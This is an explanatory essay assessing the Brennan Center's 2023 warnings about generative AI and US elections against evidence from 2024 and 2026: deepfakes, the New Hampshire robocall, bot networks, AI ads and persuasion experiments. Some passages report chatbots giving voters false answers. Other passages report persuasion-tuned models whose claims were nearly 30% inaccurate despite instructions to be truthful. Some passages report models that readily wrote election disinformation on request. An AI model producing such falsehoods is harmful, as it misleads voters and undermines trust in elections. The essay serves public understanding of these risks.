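# The Brennan Center's 2023 warning about AI and elections, and what followed

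## What the 2023 analysis warned of, and on what grounds

On 13 June 2023 the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University's law school, published *How AI Puts Elections at Risk — And the Needed Safeguards*. Mekela Panditharatne, a lawyer in the center's democracy programme, wrote it with Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University. They described how people could use generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request) to deceive voters and election offices during the 2024 US elections, and proposed safeguards.

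The tools were new to most people. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a few weeks after the midterm elections, so the 2024 campaign would be the first national one in which anyone could use such a program. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a kind of AI that produces text. Over the same months, image generators had become good enough to turn a short description into a lifelike picture, and voice-cloning software could imitate a person from very little recorded speech. Panditharatne and Giansiracusa also pointed to two less obvious changes. Search engines were starting to answer questions through chatbots, and researchers had learned to train small models on the output of large ones. A custom version almost as good as the original could then run on a laptop, outside the control of the company that made the original.

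A deepfake is a realistic image, recording or video, made or altered with AI, of something that did not happen. A cheap fake also misrepresents events, but it is made without AI, by cutting or slowing down real footage, staging a scene, or putting a false caption on a true picture. Misinformation is false information, whatever the intent, and disinformation is false information that someone spreads to deceive. An influence operation is an organised, usually covert, effort to sway public opinion, often by or for a state. Voter suppression means keeping eligible people from voting, for example through false information about how to vote, intimidation or wrongful removal from the rolls. Provenance data (a watermark, a signature or metadata) records where a piece of media came from and whether AI made it.

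### The seven warnings

The original text has no numbered list. The grouping below, and the numbers, are an addition for ease of reference.

1. Fake scandals and invented voting glitches go viral. A lifelike fake used to take skill. Now almost anyone can make one in seconds, at little or no cost, so there could be many more of them at election time.
2. Masses of machine-written posts fake public agreement. A language model can phrase one opinion in endless ways, and a reader who meets a false story everywhere may conclude that many people believe it.
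3. Chatbots tailor deception to each voter. A chatbot could work from what its operator knows about a voter, change tactics as the conversation goes on, and hold any number of such conversations at once.
4. Election offices receive fake messages. These could be a wave of comments from constituents who do not exist, or phishing, in which an attacker poses as someone trustworthy to get a password or access to a system. AI-written text and cloned voices would let the attacker fit the trick to the particular official.
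5. Foreign influence operations get cheaper and make fewer mistakes. Earlier Russian campaigns gave themselves away with mistranslations and bungled idioms, which a language model can clean up. The same models could fill whole fake news sites, and these might pass for local papers in counties that no longer have one.
6. Chatbots misinform voters without anyone intending it. Language models sometimes "hallucinate": they produce fluent falsehoods, at times with footnotes to articles that do not exist. People who take election questions to a chatbot will run into some of these.
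7. People stop believing true information. Part of this is the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing real evidence as fake, because everyone knows that fakes are possible. The rest is a more general loss of trust. Voters surrounded by fakes may doubt every source, including real election officials whom somebody has imitated.

### Why elections in particular

Panditharatne and Giansiracusa argued that elections are especially exposed partly because generative AI works best when its output resembles its training data. The same false stories recur in American elections, such as claims that voting machines are insecure, that mail ballots are fraudulent, or that a small glitch officials quickly fixed was sabotage. Pictures of discarded mail ballots were used to mislead people in both 2020 and 2022. The training data therefore already contain plenty of election disinformation,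 and the models should be good at producing more.

Tests from that spring seem to support this, but they used only well-known false stories, so they could not show whether familiarity helped. Arvanitis, Sadeghi and Brewster (2023), in *Misinformation Monitor*, a publication of the news-rating company NewsGuard, asked OpenAI's models to write up 100 such stories. GPT-3.5 produced 80 of them and GPT-4 all 100. The Brennan text cites one of these tests as evidence, a request for a Soviet-style message claiming that the US government created HIV. GPT-4 wrote it, but GPT-3.5 debunked the claim, according to Axios' *GPT-4 readily spouts misinformation, study finds* (2023). Training data also contain rebuttals of famous lies. The list of stories included hoaxes about COVID-19 vaccines and the Sandy Hook school shooting. If recurring falsehoods make a subject vulnerable, then public health is as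 vulnerable as elections.

*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2024) tested 13 models with 2,200 requests based on claims that the researchers had made up. The claims in one set were that the voting date in a British town had moved to 26 July, or that a library card counted as voter ID. The claims in the other were that a named member of Parliament had misused campaign funds or been caught with drugs. Only three models explicitly refused more than a tenth of the requests in any category. The researchers then showed 2,340 people a selection of the output mixed with human-written items, and asked whether a human or a model had written each one. For nine of the 13 models, participants attributed the output to a human more than half the time.

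So a particular lie does not need to be in a model's training data for the model to produce it. Familiarity with the genre would not set elections apart either, because training data includes examples of nearly every genre, not only old tricks such as false voting dates. A weaker version of the argument, that models write less convincingly about unfamiliar material, may still hold. Participants labelled machine-written items as human 53% of the time when the subject was an MP and the supposed author was left-wing, 48% when the author was right-wing, and 44% when a right-wing author complained about a changed date for local elections in London. Ten of the 13 models did worst on this last task. Training data contains little local detail of that sort, so the result fits this idea, but the gap is small and the London experiment used only Londoners as judges.

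There is also a consideration on the other side. A false story that returns every two years is one that officials can prepare for.

### The comparison with Russia in 2016

Panditharatne and Giansiracusa supported their fifth warning with figures. They wrote that in 2016, state-linked Russian organisations employed hundreds of people and had over a million dollars a month for information warfare aimed at the US presidential election. With generative AI, they wrote, a similar effort would need a fraction of the staff and less money.

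These figures match the ones in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*, the 2018 indictment of the St Petersburg company that ran the operation, but there they cover more than the American campaign. The "hundreds" worked on all of the company's online operations. The monthly budget, over $1.25 million by September 2016, paid for Project Lakhta, which also targeted Russians and audiences in other countries. The team that dealt with the United States had just over eighty people in July 2016. In a later case, the department put Lakhta's proposed budget at more than $35 million for January 2016 to June 2018 and said only a portion of it went to activities directed at the United States. The true baseline is therefore lower than the comparison implies, though nobody has published the size of the difference.

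What about the savings? Five months before the Brennan text, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) had already set out the basic reasoning, and two months after it Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, turned that reasoning into a model. Suppose a propagandist earns $w$ an hour and writes $L$ posts in that time, so that a post costs $w/L$. Now let a language model write drafts while the propagandist only checks them, $\alpha$ times faster than writing. Each draft costs $IC$ in computing, and a share $p$ of the drafts is usable. The machine is cheaper when

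$$\left(\frac{w}{\alpha L} + IC\right)\frac{1}{p} < \frac{w}{L}$$

Musser used press reports on Russian operations, which paid roughly $1.41 to $9.53 an hour, to estimate that a human-written post cost 44 cents on average. Computing costs at most a couple of cents per draft, so it hardly affects the result, and using a model saves money roughly when $\alpha > 1/p$, where $\alpha$ is the number of drafts a person can check in the time it takes to write one and $p$ is the share of drafts that are usable. Someone who can check five drafts in that time saves money if more than one in five is usable. Musser was unsure how fast checking would be and tried speeds from two to ten times that of writing. The break-even point came out at about 25% usable drafts, and a highly reliable model cut the cost of content by up to 70%.

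That is good support for the direction of the claim but weaker support for its size, because the 70% saving applies only to writing posts. Musser stressed that maintaining a network of fake accounts and finding channels for the content may cost some operations more than the writing does. If writing took half the budget, to use an invented figure, the overall saving would be 35%. The Russian company also sent employees to the United States under false pretences, bought advertisements and paid real Americans to take part in rallies, none of which a language model does. Musser's reasoning about quality supports the warning, because human propagandists often paste the same message many times, which helps investigators catch them, and a language model is less prone to repeat itself.

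### The incidents

The rest of the evidence consists of cases, most of them from the preceding year, and they carry less weight the closer one looks.

The analysis opens with an example from Chicago. On 27 February 2023, the eve of the mayoral election, a Twitter account named Chicago Lakefront News posted a picture of the candidate Paul Vallas with a recording in which a voice like his made light of police killings, as Kahn (2023) recounted in *Fortune*. Panditharatne and Giansiracusa wrote that it "went viral", but its audience was in the thousands, and Twitter quickly took the clip down and suspended the account, according to CBS News' *Vallas campaign condemns deepfake video posted to Twitter*. An expert CBS consulted could not tell exactly how the clip was made. Still, the episode is a better reason to worry about elections than the argument about training data, because a correction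 that arrives the day after an election is of no use.

A fake video of President Biden announcing a military draft for the war in Ukraine reached a far larger audience. In the original video, the right-wing commentator Jack Posobiec appeared right after the clip and told viewers that AI had made it. The fact-checking site Snopes found that Posobiec's own tweet didn't mention this, and that another account posted the clip as breaking news. One misleading tweet drew over 8 million views by the Brennan Center's count. AI made the footage, but much as with a cheap fake, it became deceptive when someone posted it with a false caption.

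In April 2023, the Republican National Committee released a thirty-second video depicting invented crises in a second Biden term, including a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. A small disclaimer in the corner read "Built with AI imagery" (Michigan Public, 2023). The Council on Foreign Relations called it the first national campaign advertisement made entirely of AI images. The video is evidence that campaigns would use AI tools, but it does not show that they would use them to deceive voters.

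Wolf News, a sham broadcaster with AI-generated presenters, is the main example of a state-aligned operation. The network-analysis firm Graphika discovered it in late 2022 and traced the presenters to a commercial video service that cost from $30 a month. The firm had never before seen such an operation use video of people who do not exist. But Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It* records that none of the videos passed 300 views and that the scripts were full of grammatical errors. AI was supposed to remove such errors, and Graphika did expect the quality to improve.

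For the fake-constituent warning, the Brennan text cites a researcher who "duped Idaho state officials in 2019". In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, Weiss describes sending 1,001 machine-written comments about Idaho's Medicaid plans to a federal website, Medicaid.gov, rather than to state officials, and later withdrawing them. The comments made up 55.3% of everything the site received on the subject, and 108 survey participants who tried to tell them from other comments did no better than chance. Weiss used the smallest version of GPT-2, which was far weaker than any model available in 2023. This is probably the strongest of all the cases because it tested the feared tactic, although no election office was involved.

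Gabon is the example for the liar's dividend. President Ali Bongo left for medical treatment abroad in October 2018 and stayed out of public view. When the government released a video of his New Year's address, opponents declared it a deepfake. Soldiers attempted a coup a week later, citing the video's oddness. Experts consulted for Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019) would not commit either way. MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* reports that forensic analysis has not shown the video to be fake, and attributes Bongo's appearance mostly to poor health, makeup and cosmetic surgery. So people did reject a probably genuine video because it might be AI. But the government had not admitted until December that Bongo had had a stroke, and it is hard to say how suspicious people would have been even without deepfakes.

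Panditharatne and Giansiracusa extrapolated from cases like these and from deepfakes of Senator Elizabeth Warren and Ukraine's President Zelenskyy. They reasoned that because something had happened once or twice and the tools were getting better and cheaper, it "could proliferate in 2024". This inference skips several steps. People who can make a fake must also want to, the fake must reach voters, the voters must believe it, and the belief must change what they do. The incidents are evidence mostly for the first step.

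### What the text left to later papers

The analysis describes its scenarios in a sentence or two each, without naming an attacker or target state or giving a sequence of events. Its stated subject is disinformation in 2024. It briefly mentions voter suppression and the risk of racial bias in the software that some offices use to maintain voter rolls and check signatures. The center promised separate papers on suppression, election security and the use of AI in running elections. A joint series with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology followed in November 2023. Its first pieces covered election security and fake messages from constituents, according to the Brennan Center's *Technology and Elections Experts on AI’s Benefits and Dangers to 2024 Elections* (2023).

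The Brennan Center published *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* on 16 April 2024, after robocalls in a cloned Biden voice had urged New Hampshire voters to skip the primary. The paper describes two ways AI could add to old methods of suppression. One is deception about voting, such as a false date, a fabricated emergency at a polling place or a copy of an election website. The other is the mass challenge, in which private citizens ask officials to strike other people from the rolls. A handful of activists in Georgia had used crude data matching to challenge close to 100,000 registrations around the 2022 election. A newer tool called EagleAI compares voter lists with unreliable sources such as scraped obituaries and prepares the challenge forms in a few clicks. The paper is more cautious about persuasion than its predecessor. It argues that AI will not "magically transform" persuasion,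 because partisanship and motivated reasoning shape beliefs so strongly, but that a small effect across millions of voters could still matter. Its proposals include liability for people who knowingly build tools to deceive voters about voting, human review of every AI-assisted removal from the rolls, a ban on challenges based on automated matching, and advance rebuttal of recurring false stories.

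### What "could" commits anyone to

The word "could" appears seventeen times in the 2023 text before the proposals begin. Panditharatne and Giansiracusa gave no probabilities and did not estimate how many fakes would appear, how many voters would see them, or how many votes might change. They made one firmer claim, that voters who use chatbots and AI search "will likely" encounter misinformation. This is the easiest of the seven warnings to check.

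The other warnings are only about what could happen, so they are hard to disprove. A single deepfake scandal anywhere in the country bears out the claim that such scandals could occur, and a quiet election does not refute it. PolitiFact reported that 2024 fell short of the worst fears, but that contradicts almost nothing in the text. In its defence, this was a short policy paper from well over a year before the vote, and a possibility is reason enough for easy precautions such as verifying election officials' social media accounts. It is a much weaker reason for making companies prove that a product is safe before they release it, which was also on the list of options. Before imposing that requirement, a legislator would want to know how often each of these things happens, how many voters it reaches, and whether AI achieves anything that a simple fake made without it would not.

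## What was recorded in the 2024 and 2026 elections

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of people in the state got a phone call in a voice that sounded like Joe Biden's. The voice urged Democrats to save their vote for November and said that voting that Tuesday would only help Donald Trump. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had ordered the recording from Paul Carpenter, a magician in New Orleans. Carpenter told NBC News that it took about 20 minutes and cost $1 to make, and that Kramer paid $150 for it.

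The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone networks, fined Kramer $6 million. New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him on all charges in June 2025. Kramer had admitted arranging the calls and said he did it as a warning about AI. The defence argued that the primary was not a real election because the national party had not sanctioned it. Nobody has established whether the calls stopped anyone from voting.

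### Fake scandals, and how many there were

The robocall was the most famous case of its kind in 2024, so it is a poor guide to how common such cases were. *WIRED* magazine kept a list of known uses of AI in that year's elections worldwide. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 entries in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in December 2024. For each, they asked whether anyone had meant to deceive and, if so, what it would have cost to make something similar without AI.

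Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Many of these were campaigns improving their own material. One California candidate with laryngitis typed messages for a clone of his voice to read to voters. But these cases were not all harmless, since they also include chatbots that gave voters wrong answers. The other 39 include four financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 attempts to deceive people about politics. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that a photo editor, video editor or voice actor could have produced each of the 39 deceptive cases for a few hundred dollars at most, and one video on the list turned out to feature a hired actor.

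The News Literacy Project, which documented misinformation about the 2024 US election, found seven cheap fakes, which are made without AI, for every item made with AI. One cheap fake slowed down Kamala Harris's speech so that she seemed to slur her words, and another used actors to accuse her of a hit-and-run. Kapoor and Narayanan cite ratios of about ten to one for a fact-checker in India and more than twenty to one in Bangladesh.

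All these counts include only items that somebody noticed. They would miss a fake that fooled everyone, and they would miss most machine-written text, which has no telltale flaws like the hands or shadows in a bad deepfake. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that *WIRED*'s list may have many gaps, but they point out that a similar list from the German Marshall Fund, started in September 2023, had only 133 entries. Reporters and the victim's staff would also have investigated any fake scandal big enough to disrupt a national campaign. The lists are therefore decent evidence that there were few large AI scandals in 2024, but poor evidence about small ones.

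Kapoor and Narayanan conclude more broadly that getting a falsehood in front of people has always been harder than making one, and that AI does not make this easier. They argue that what spreads depends on demand. People look for and share claims that fit what they already believe, so a crude fake is good enough for them, and even a perfect one will rarely convince people who believe otherwise. The pictures Trump shared to suggest that Taylor Swift's fans supported him fit this account well. They became news because he posted them. Some were AI-generated, two showed a real supporter in a real T-shirt, and anyone with Photoshop could have made the rest.

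The robocall fits less well. Kramer needed only a list of phone numbers, not followers or help from a social media algorithm. A lie about how voting works can also work without appealing to anyone's political views, as long as it reaches people who don't know better. Here, those people were Democrats willing to believe that the president had called to tell them to stay home, though Kapoor and Narayanan doubt there were many. The robocall better supports their argument about cost, because a human impersonator would probably have charged close to the $150 Kramer paid.

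But a few hundred dollars is the price of one item, so it is no guide to what happens when someone wants a hundred thousand different items or a separate version for each voter.

### Faked agreement

At least one large-scale American case of this is well documented. *Digital Yard Signs*, a 2024 report by researchers at Clemson University, described a network of at least 686 X accounts that had posted more than 130,000 times since January of that year. The accounts used language models to write replies supporting Trump and other Republican candidates. The researchers could not say who was behind the network.

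Without AI, writing the 130,000 posts would have cost about $57,000, at Musser's estimate of 44 cents per human-written post. In Musser's best case, a language model would save about $40,000 of that. A well-funded campaign or a foreign government could easily pay the full price, but one enthusiast probably could not. AI may therefore matter here more by making small operations possible than by making large ones larger. The number of posts does not show whether readers mistook them for public opinion, which was the second half of the warning.

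The Brennan Center's *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI* (Panditharatne, Norden and colleagues, 2025) also lists bot networks among the things that candidates and their supporters built with AI in 2024, along with translations, memes and help with voter outreach.

### Election offices and voter rolls

The fourth warning has the least recorded evidence. Panditharatne and colleagues report that intelligence agencies and technology companies caught Russian, North Korean, Iranian and Chinese operations trying out language models for reconnaissance, translation and phishing. They describe attacks on American election offices only as a possibility. Derek Tisler, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, later called AI-assisted cyberattacks an "emerging danger" and argued that the defences election officials had built over ten years would still provide critical protection.

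The lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that none occurred. A phishing email does not show whether a person or a program wrote it, and an office that falls for one has little reason to publicise it. Panditharatne and colleagues recommend creating a system for officials to report harm from AI, which suggests that nobody was collecting such reports systematically.

Fake constituents pose the same difficulty. In 2017, before language models could write well, bots sent the FCC more than a million comments about its rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Investigators uncovered the scheme partly because so many of the comments had the same sentence structure. Comments written by a modern language model would not have that pattern.

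Challenges to voter registrations are easier to document, because somebody has to file them. In 2024 activists used EagleAI, the list-matching tool, to file challenges faster than before. Panditharatne and colleagues describe these challenges as meritless and say they created extra work for election offices and a risk to eligible voters. They do not say how many voters lost their registration because of the tool. At least one county election board had voted by December 2023 to buy the software for its own use. Matching records does not require the convincing prose or cloned voices that the 2023 warnings were about.

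### Foreign operations

The 2023 analysis predicted that language models would fill fake news sites. Panditharatne and colleagues write that in 2024 foreign adversaries set up copycat news sites and filled them with what appeared to be AI-generated stories.

One such site, DCWeekly, posed as a Washington news outlet and had ties to Russia. In *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Morgan Wack and colleagues found that the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects after it began using a language model. When they showed people articles from both periods, the later ones were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. A before-and-after comparison of one site cannot rule out that something else changed at the same time, such as its budget. Even so, this is the best evidence against the view that production costs don't matter. If costs had never limited DCWeekly's output, a cheaper way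 of writing should have made little difference to it. The findings do not show that more people read or believed the site, so the argument about distribution still stands on those questions.

Other evidence from that autumn suggests that AI made foreign operations easier to run but did little else for them. In September 2024 US intelligence officials told reporters that it was helping these operations work faster and better but had not revolutionised them. OpenAI reported in October that it had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks that year, some of them concerned with hacking rather than influence, and had seen no sign that its models helped any of them build a viral audience. However, the company was judging the harm done by its own product and could see only the operations it had caught. The hit-and-run video about Harris also suggests that AI added little, since the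 Russian group to which Microsoft traced it hired an actor even though it could have used any AI tool on the market.

The record for 2026 is less complete. *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler 2026) draws on threat reports from technology firms and independent monitors, which it says offer only "a glimpse" of how foreign adversaries are changing tactics. The companies find such operations by looking for coordinated accounts and suspicious use of their models' APIs, and they decide what to publish. Before the midterms, the Brennan Center urged them to report regularly and give the scale of each campaign. It also asked the federal government to restore resources for tracking election disinformation. The Justice Department had disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025. With fewer people looking for these operations, a low number of reports in 2026 would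 be less reassuring than the same number in 2024.

### Calling real evidence fake

In August 2024 Trump claimed that Harris had used AI to invent the crowd in a photograph of her rally at Detroit's airport. Thousands of people had been there, and several news organisations had filmed them. This is a nearly pure example of the liar's dividend. Unlike the government of Gabon, which had hidden its president's stroke, the Harris campaign had done nothing to make the picture suspicious, and Trump needed only one social media post to deny that the crowd was real.

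The claim was so easy to disprove that it may have convinced only people who wanted to believe it, as Kapoor and Narayanan's account of demand would predict. Denying a grainy recording of an event with no other witnesses would better test whether such claims work. Although Kapoor and Narayanan are sceptical about AI misinformation, they count the liar's dividend among the technology's real dangers. It is also the one warning that lists of AI-generated content will miss, because these cases don't involve any.

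### Two verdicts on 2024

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, published in July 2025, communication researchers Simon and Altay argued that people had worried too much about AI's effect on elections. They reviewed the evidence from elections in 2023 and 2024, when nearly half the world's population had a chance to vote, and concluded that AI mattered much less than older influences, including politicians' own willingness to lie.

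Most of their explanation is that changing people's votes is hard with any tool, not just AI. One analysis they cite pooled 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections and found that the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. In another experiment, researchers removed political ads from Facebook and Instagram users' feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout, political knowledge or feelings about the candidates. If professional campaigns that spend billions achieve so little, trolls using AI-generated images are unlikely to do better. Simon and Altay had also been sceptical in print in 2023, as had Kapoor and Narayanan. They deserve some credit for that, since most of the prominent forecasts made that year were wrong.

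The argument is strongest against the idea that fakes would change people's minds about candidates. It is weaker against lies about when and where to vote, which can work without changing anyone's political opinions. It also rests on experiments with ordinary advertising, so it applies to chatbots only if conversations persuade no better than advertisements. Later experiments have tested this directly. Simon and Altay still see dangers to elections. They think the focus on AI draws attention away from disenfranchisement, intimidation of election officials and attacks on journalists.

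The Brennan Center had published its own assessment in February 2025. "Were the fears and promises overhyped? Yes and no," wrote Panditharatne and colleagues. They conceded that the worst cases had not come to pass and that it would be "a stretch" to say AI had transformed the election. To show that the fears were not all overhyped, they listed things people did with AI, including the robocall, the copycat sites and the voter challenges. These examples show that several of the dangers were real, but they are not evidence of effects, which the report does not estimate. Panditharatne and colleagues also wrote that AI played a role few could have imagined two years earlier, although Panditharatne, lead author of both reports, had anticipated most of it in June 2023.

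They also predicted that the experiments of 2024 would become a normal part of both attacking and defending elections within a few years. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, likewise cautioned against mistaking the calm of 2024 for stability.

### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

By one count, political groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) credits the figure to the journalism institute Poynter.

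It looks like the last point in a series from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising. The project had found 33 such ads and about $20 million by May, 164 ads and just under $80 million by early September, and 220 videos and $137 million by 11 October. It had found less than $50,000 for 2024, which would also explain the multiple of 3,000.

Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) covers ads on broadcast television, streaming television and digital platforms. It counts ads that carry an AI disclaimer, ads that the press or the tracking firm AdImpact has reported as AI-made, and ads that look AI-made to the project's own coders. The total is based on AdImpact's estimate of what each ad cost to run, so an ad counts in full even if only a small part of it is AI-made. The project misses ads whose use of AI nobody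 spotted. "We are able to catch the obvious deepfakes," its co-director Michael Franz said in Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, but not the subtler uses.

Advertisers in US Senate races spent $463 million in the two weeks to 11 October, based on the party totals in Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). Spending on all the AI advertising the project had identified by that date, across all races, was less than a third of that.

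Several factors probably kept the 2024 figure small. Travis Ridout, another co-director, said in Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) that campaigns are slow to adopt new technology because they worry about ethics and about how their own voters will react. A November 2025 study that PolitiFact cites found that campaigns had feared a bad reception from the public and the press. The count also leaves out phone calls and anything that nobody paid to promote, such as Trump's Swift pictures. And the project published its first count of AI ads only in May 2026, so it may not have searched the 2024 ads as thoroughly. The growth is surely enormous, but "3,000 times" sounds more precise than it is because the 2024 figure was almost zero.

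By October, Republican campaigns and allied committees accounted for 81% of these ads and 88% of the spending. In the September count, pro-Democratic sponsors accounted for 11% of the ads. Ridout's explanation is that Republican voters, whose leaders had championed AI, were less likely to object to it.

More than 70% of the 220 videos had no disclosure that AI was involved. The true share is probably higher, because a disclaimer is one way researchers identify an ad for the count, while an ad without one is counted only if its use of AI is noticeable or a reporter covers it.

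The 2023 analysis had mainly stressed deceivers who hide behind a fake news account or a crowd of invented citizens. These ads came from campaigns and political committees, and many were too silly to fool anyone. In an Ohio ad, an AI-generated Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate for Senate, came uninvited to a birthday party and ate the leftover cake. A New York Republican showed Governor Kathy Hochul and Mayor Zohran Mamdani gardening together while they plotted to raise the cost of living. Rahmanan (2026), in *How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever*, suggests that getting people to watch and share such videos has become as important as changing their minds. Other ads put an opponent next to Hillary Clinton or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). Campaigns made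 this kind of attack ad long before they could generate the picture with AI.

But ads with an openly named sponsor can still deceive. In the Texas Senate race, the Republican Ken Paxton ran an ad in which an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered a monologue about God and gender. The crayon was a joke, but the monologue made Talarico appear to say things he never said. Other clips showed him reading his old posts on X aloud. PolitiFact found that the posts were real but the footage was not, so the clips were accurate about what Talarico wrote but misleading about how, or whether, he said it aloud. The Wesleyan count includes all of these ads with the artificial handshakes in its $187 million total, which therefore doesn't show how much was spent on deception. The ads' effect on votes is just as unclear. Brumfiel (2026)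 reported in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* that many candidates were using AI to flatter themselves and make their opponents look bad, but whether that would bring anyone to the polls was an open question.

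## What experiments and tests of AI systems show

Counting deepfakes cannot show how they affect voters, because nobody knows how the same people would have acted without them. Experiments address this by randomly assigning who sees the material. Researchers have run such experiments on the third of the seven warnings, about chatbots that tailor deception to each voter, and on the seventh, about people who stop believing true information. The sixth, that chatbots misinform voters by accident, can be tested without a randomized experiment, by asking chatbots questions and checking their answers.

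### Chatbots that argue with voters

In a 2017 paper, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 40 field experiments and found that campaigns' attempts to persuade voters had an average effect of zero. There were exceptions. Contact long before an election could shift opinions when researchers measured the effect immediately, but the effect faded. Campaigns also had some success when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked unusually hard to find persuadable voters.

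Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can reply to the voter it is trying to persuade. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had people hold a short text conversation with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. About 2,300 Americans took part before the 2024 presidential election. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, around four times the usual effect of a video advertisement. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland the following year, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

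Roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month, according to Lin and colleagues, so the 3.9 points would have shrunk to about 1.3. A shift on the scale also doesn't necessarily change a vote, since someone whose warmth towards Harris rises from 10 to 14 out of 100 will still vote for Trump. The gap between countries may be more informative than any single figure. Americans had been hearing about Trump for nine years, which probably left a chatbot with little to add. If that explains the gap, chatbots would matter more in races where voters hardly know the candidates.

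*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, across 707 political issues, to find what makes a chatbot persuasive. The researchers varied the model's size, training and instructions, and whether it had personal information about the participant. Personal information added little. Extra training for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51%, and telling the model to pack its replies with facts and evidence raised it by 27%. The most persuasive combination moved people by about 16 points. In a follow-up a month later, 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained.

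Models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. In the most persuasive set-up, nearly 30% of the model's factual claims were inaccurate. David Rand, who worked on both papers, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not more compelling than truth. A likelier reason is that a model told to keep producing facts runs out of good ones. Lin and colleagues also found that models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai pointed out that this happened even though the models were instructed to be truthful.

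So the third warning was partly wrong about the mechanism. Panditharatne and Giansiracusa imagined a chatbot that exploits what its operator knows about each voter. On this evidence, the operator could skip gathering data and have the chatbot give everyone a large number of claims, true or not. Because that is simpler to do, the correction does little to reduce the concern.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than expert human persuaders in written conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which argued for immigration or against the minimum wage and never declined the task. The median conversation lasted seven turns, in which the participant typed 68 words and the chatbot 614.

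One objection to these findings is that people may change their survey answers without meaning much by it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) partly answers this objection. After the conversation, researchers invited participants to sign a petition, let them give up at any stage, and counted only those who finished. The effects were still sizable. But signing a petition just after a conversation is much easier than voting weeks later.

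### Why a campaign might not see these effects

The participants had agreed to take part and were paid for their time, and Nature Asia notes that those in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. Voters outside an experiment can close the chat window. If 2% of the electorate (an invented figure) sat through a conversation with a campaign's chatbot, an effect of 3.9 points among them would come to less than a tenth of a point across the electorate. These people may also be the ones who already agree with the campaign, and the other side can run a chatbot too.

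*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compares chatbots with ordinary campaign methods. In two survey experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people were exposed to them. The researchers then simulated the cost of getting voters to talk to a chatbot. They estimated a total of $48 to $74 for each voter persuaded, against about $100 by ordinary methods, but judged that ordinary methods were still much easier to scale up.

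*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), published in November, reports a field experiment on unannounced persuasion. The eight weeks had less effect than a few minutes of persuasion in the other experiments, which could be because a hidden persuader may have to argue less openly than one that everybody expects to argue. One field experiment can't settle the matter, but the result agrees with what Kalla and Broockman found for human campaigning, and it should count for more than another laboratory result in judging what happens in an election.

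These experiments measure opinions about candidates and policies, not how many people would believe a chatbot or cloned voice that gave the wrong date for an election. Researchers can hardly test that on real voters before an election, so there is the least experimental evidence about the kind of deception that seems most dangerous in theory.

### Calling a true scandal fake

The best evidence on the liar's dividend comes from Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, who published *The Liar's Dividend* in the *American Political Science Review* in February 2024. They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal involving a politician, and some then saw a response the researchers had written for the politician. In some versions, the politician dismissed the story as misinformation and stressed that nobody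 can tell what is true any more. In others, the politician blamed opponents and urged supporters to rally round.

Both kinds of false denial raised support for the politician when the scandal was reported in text, including among people outside the politician's party. They also did better than an apology or silence, so a politician who cares only about support has a reason to lie. The denials were largely ineffective when the scandal was shown on video.

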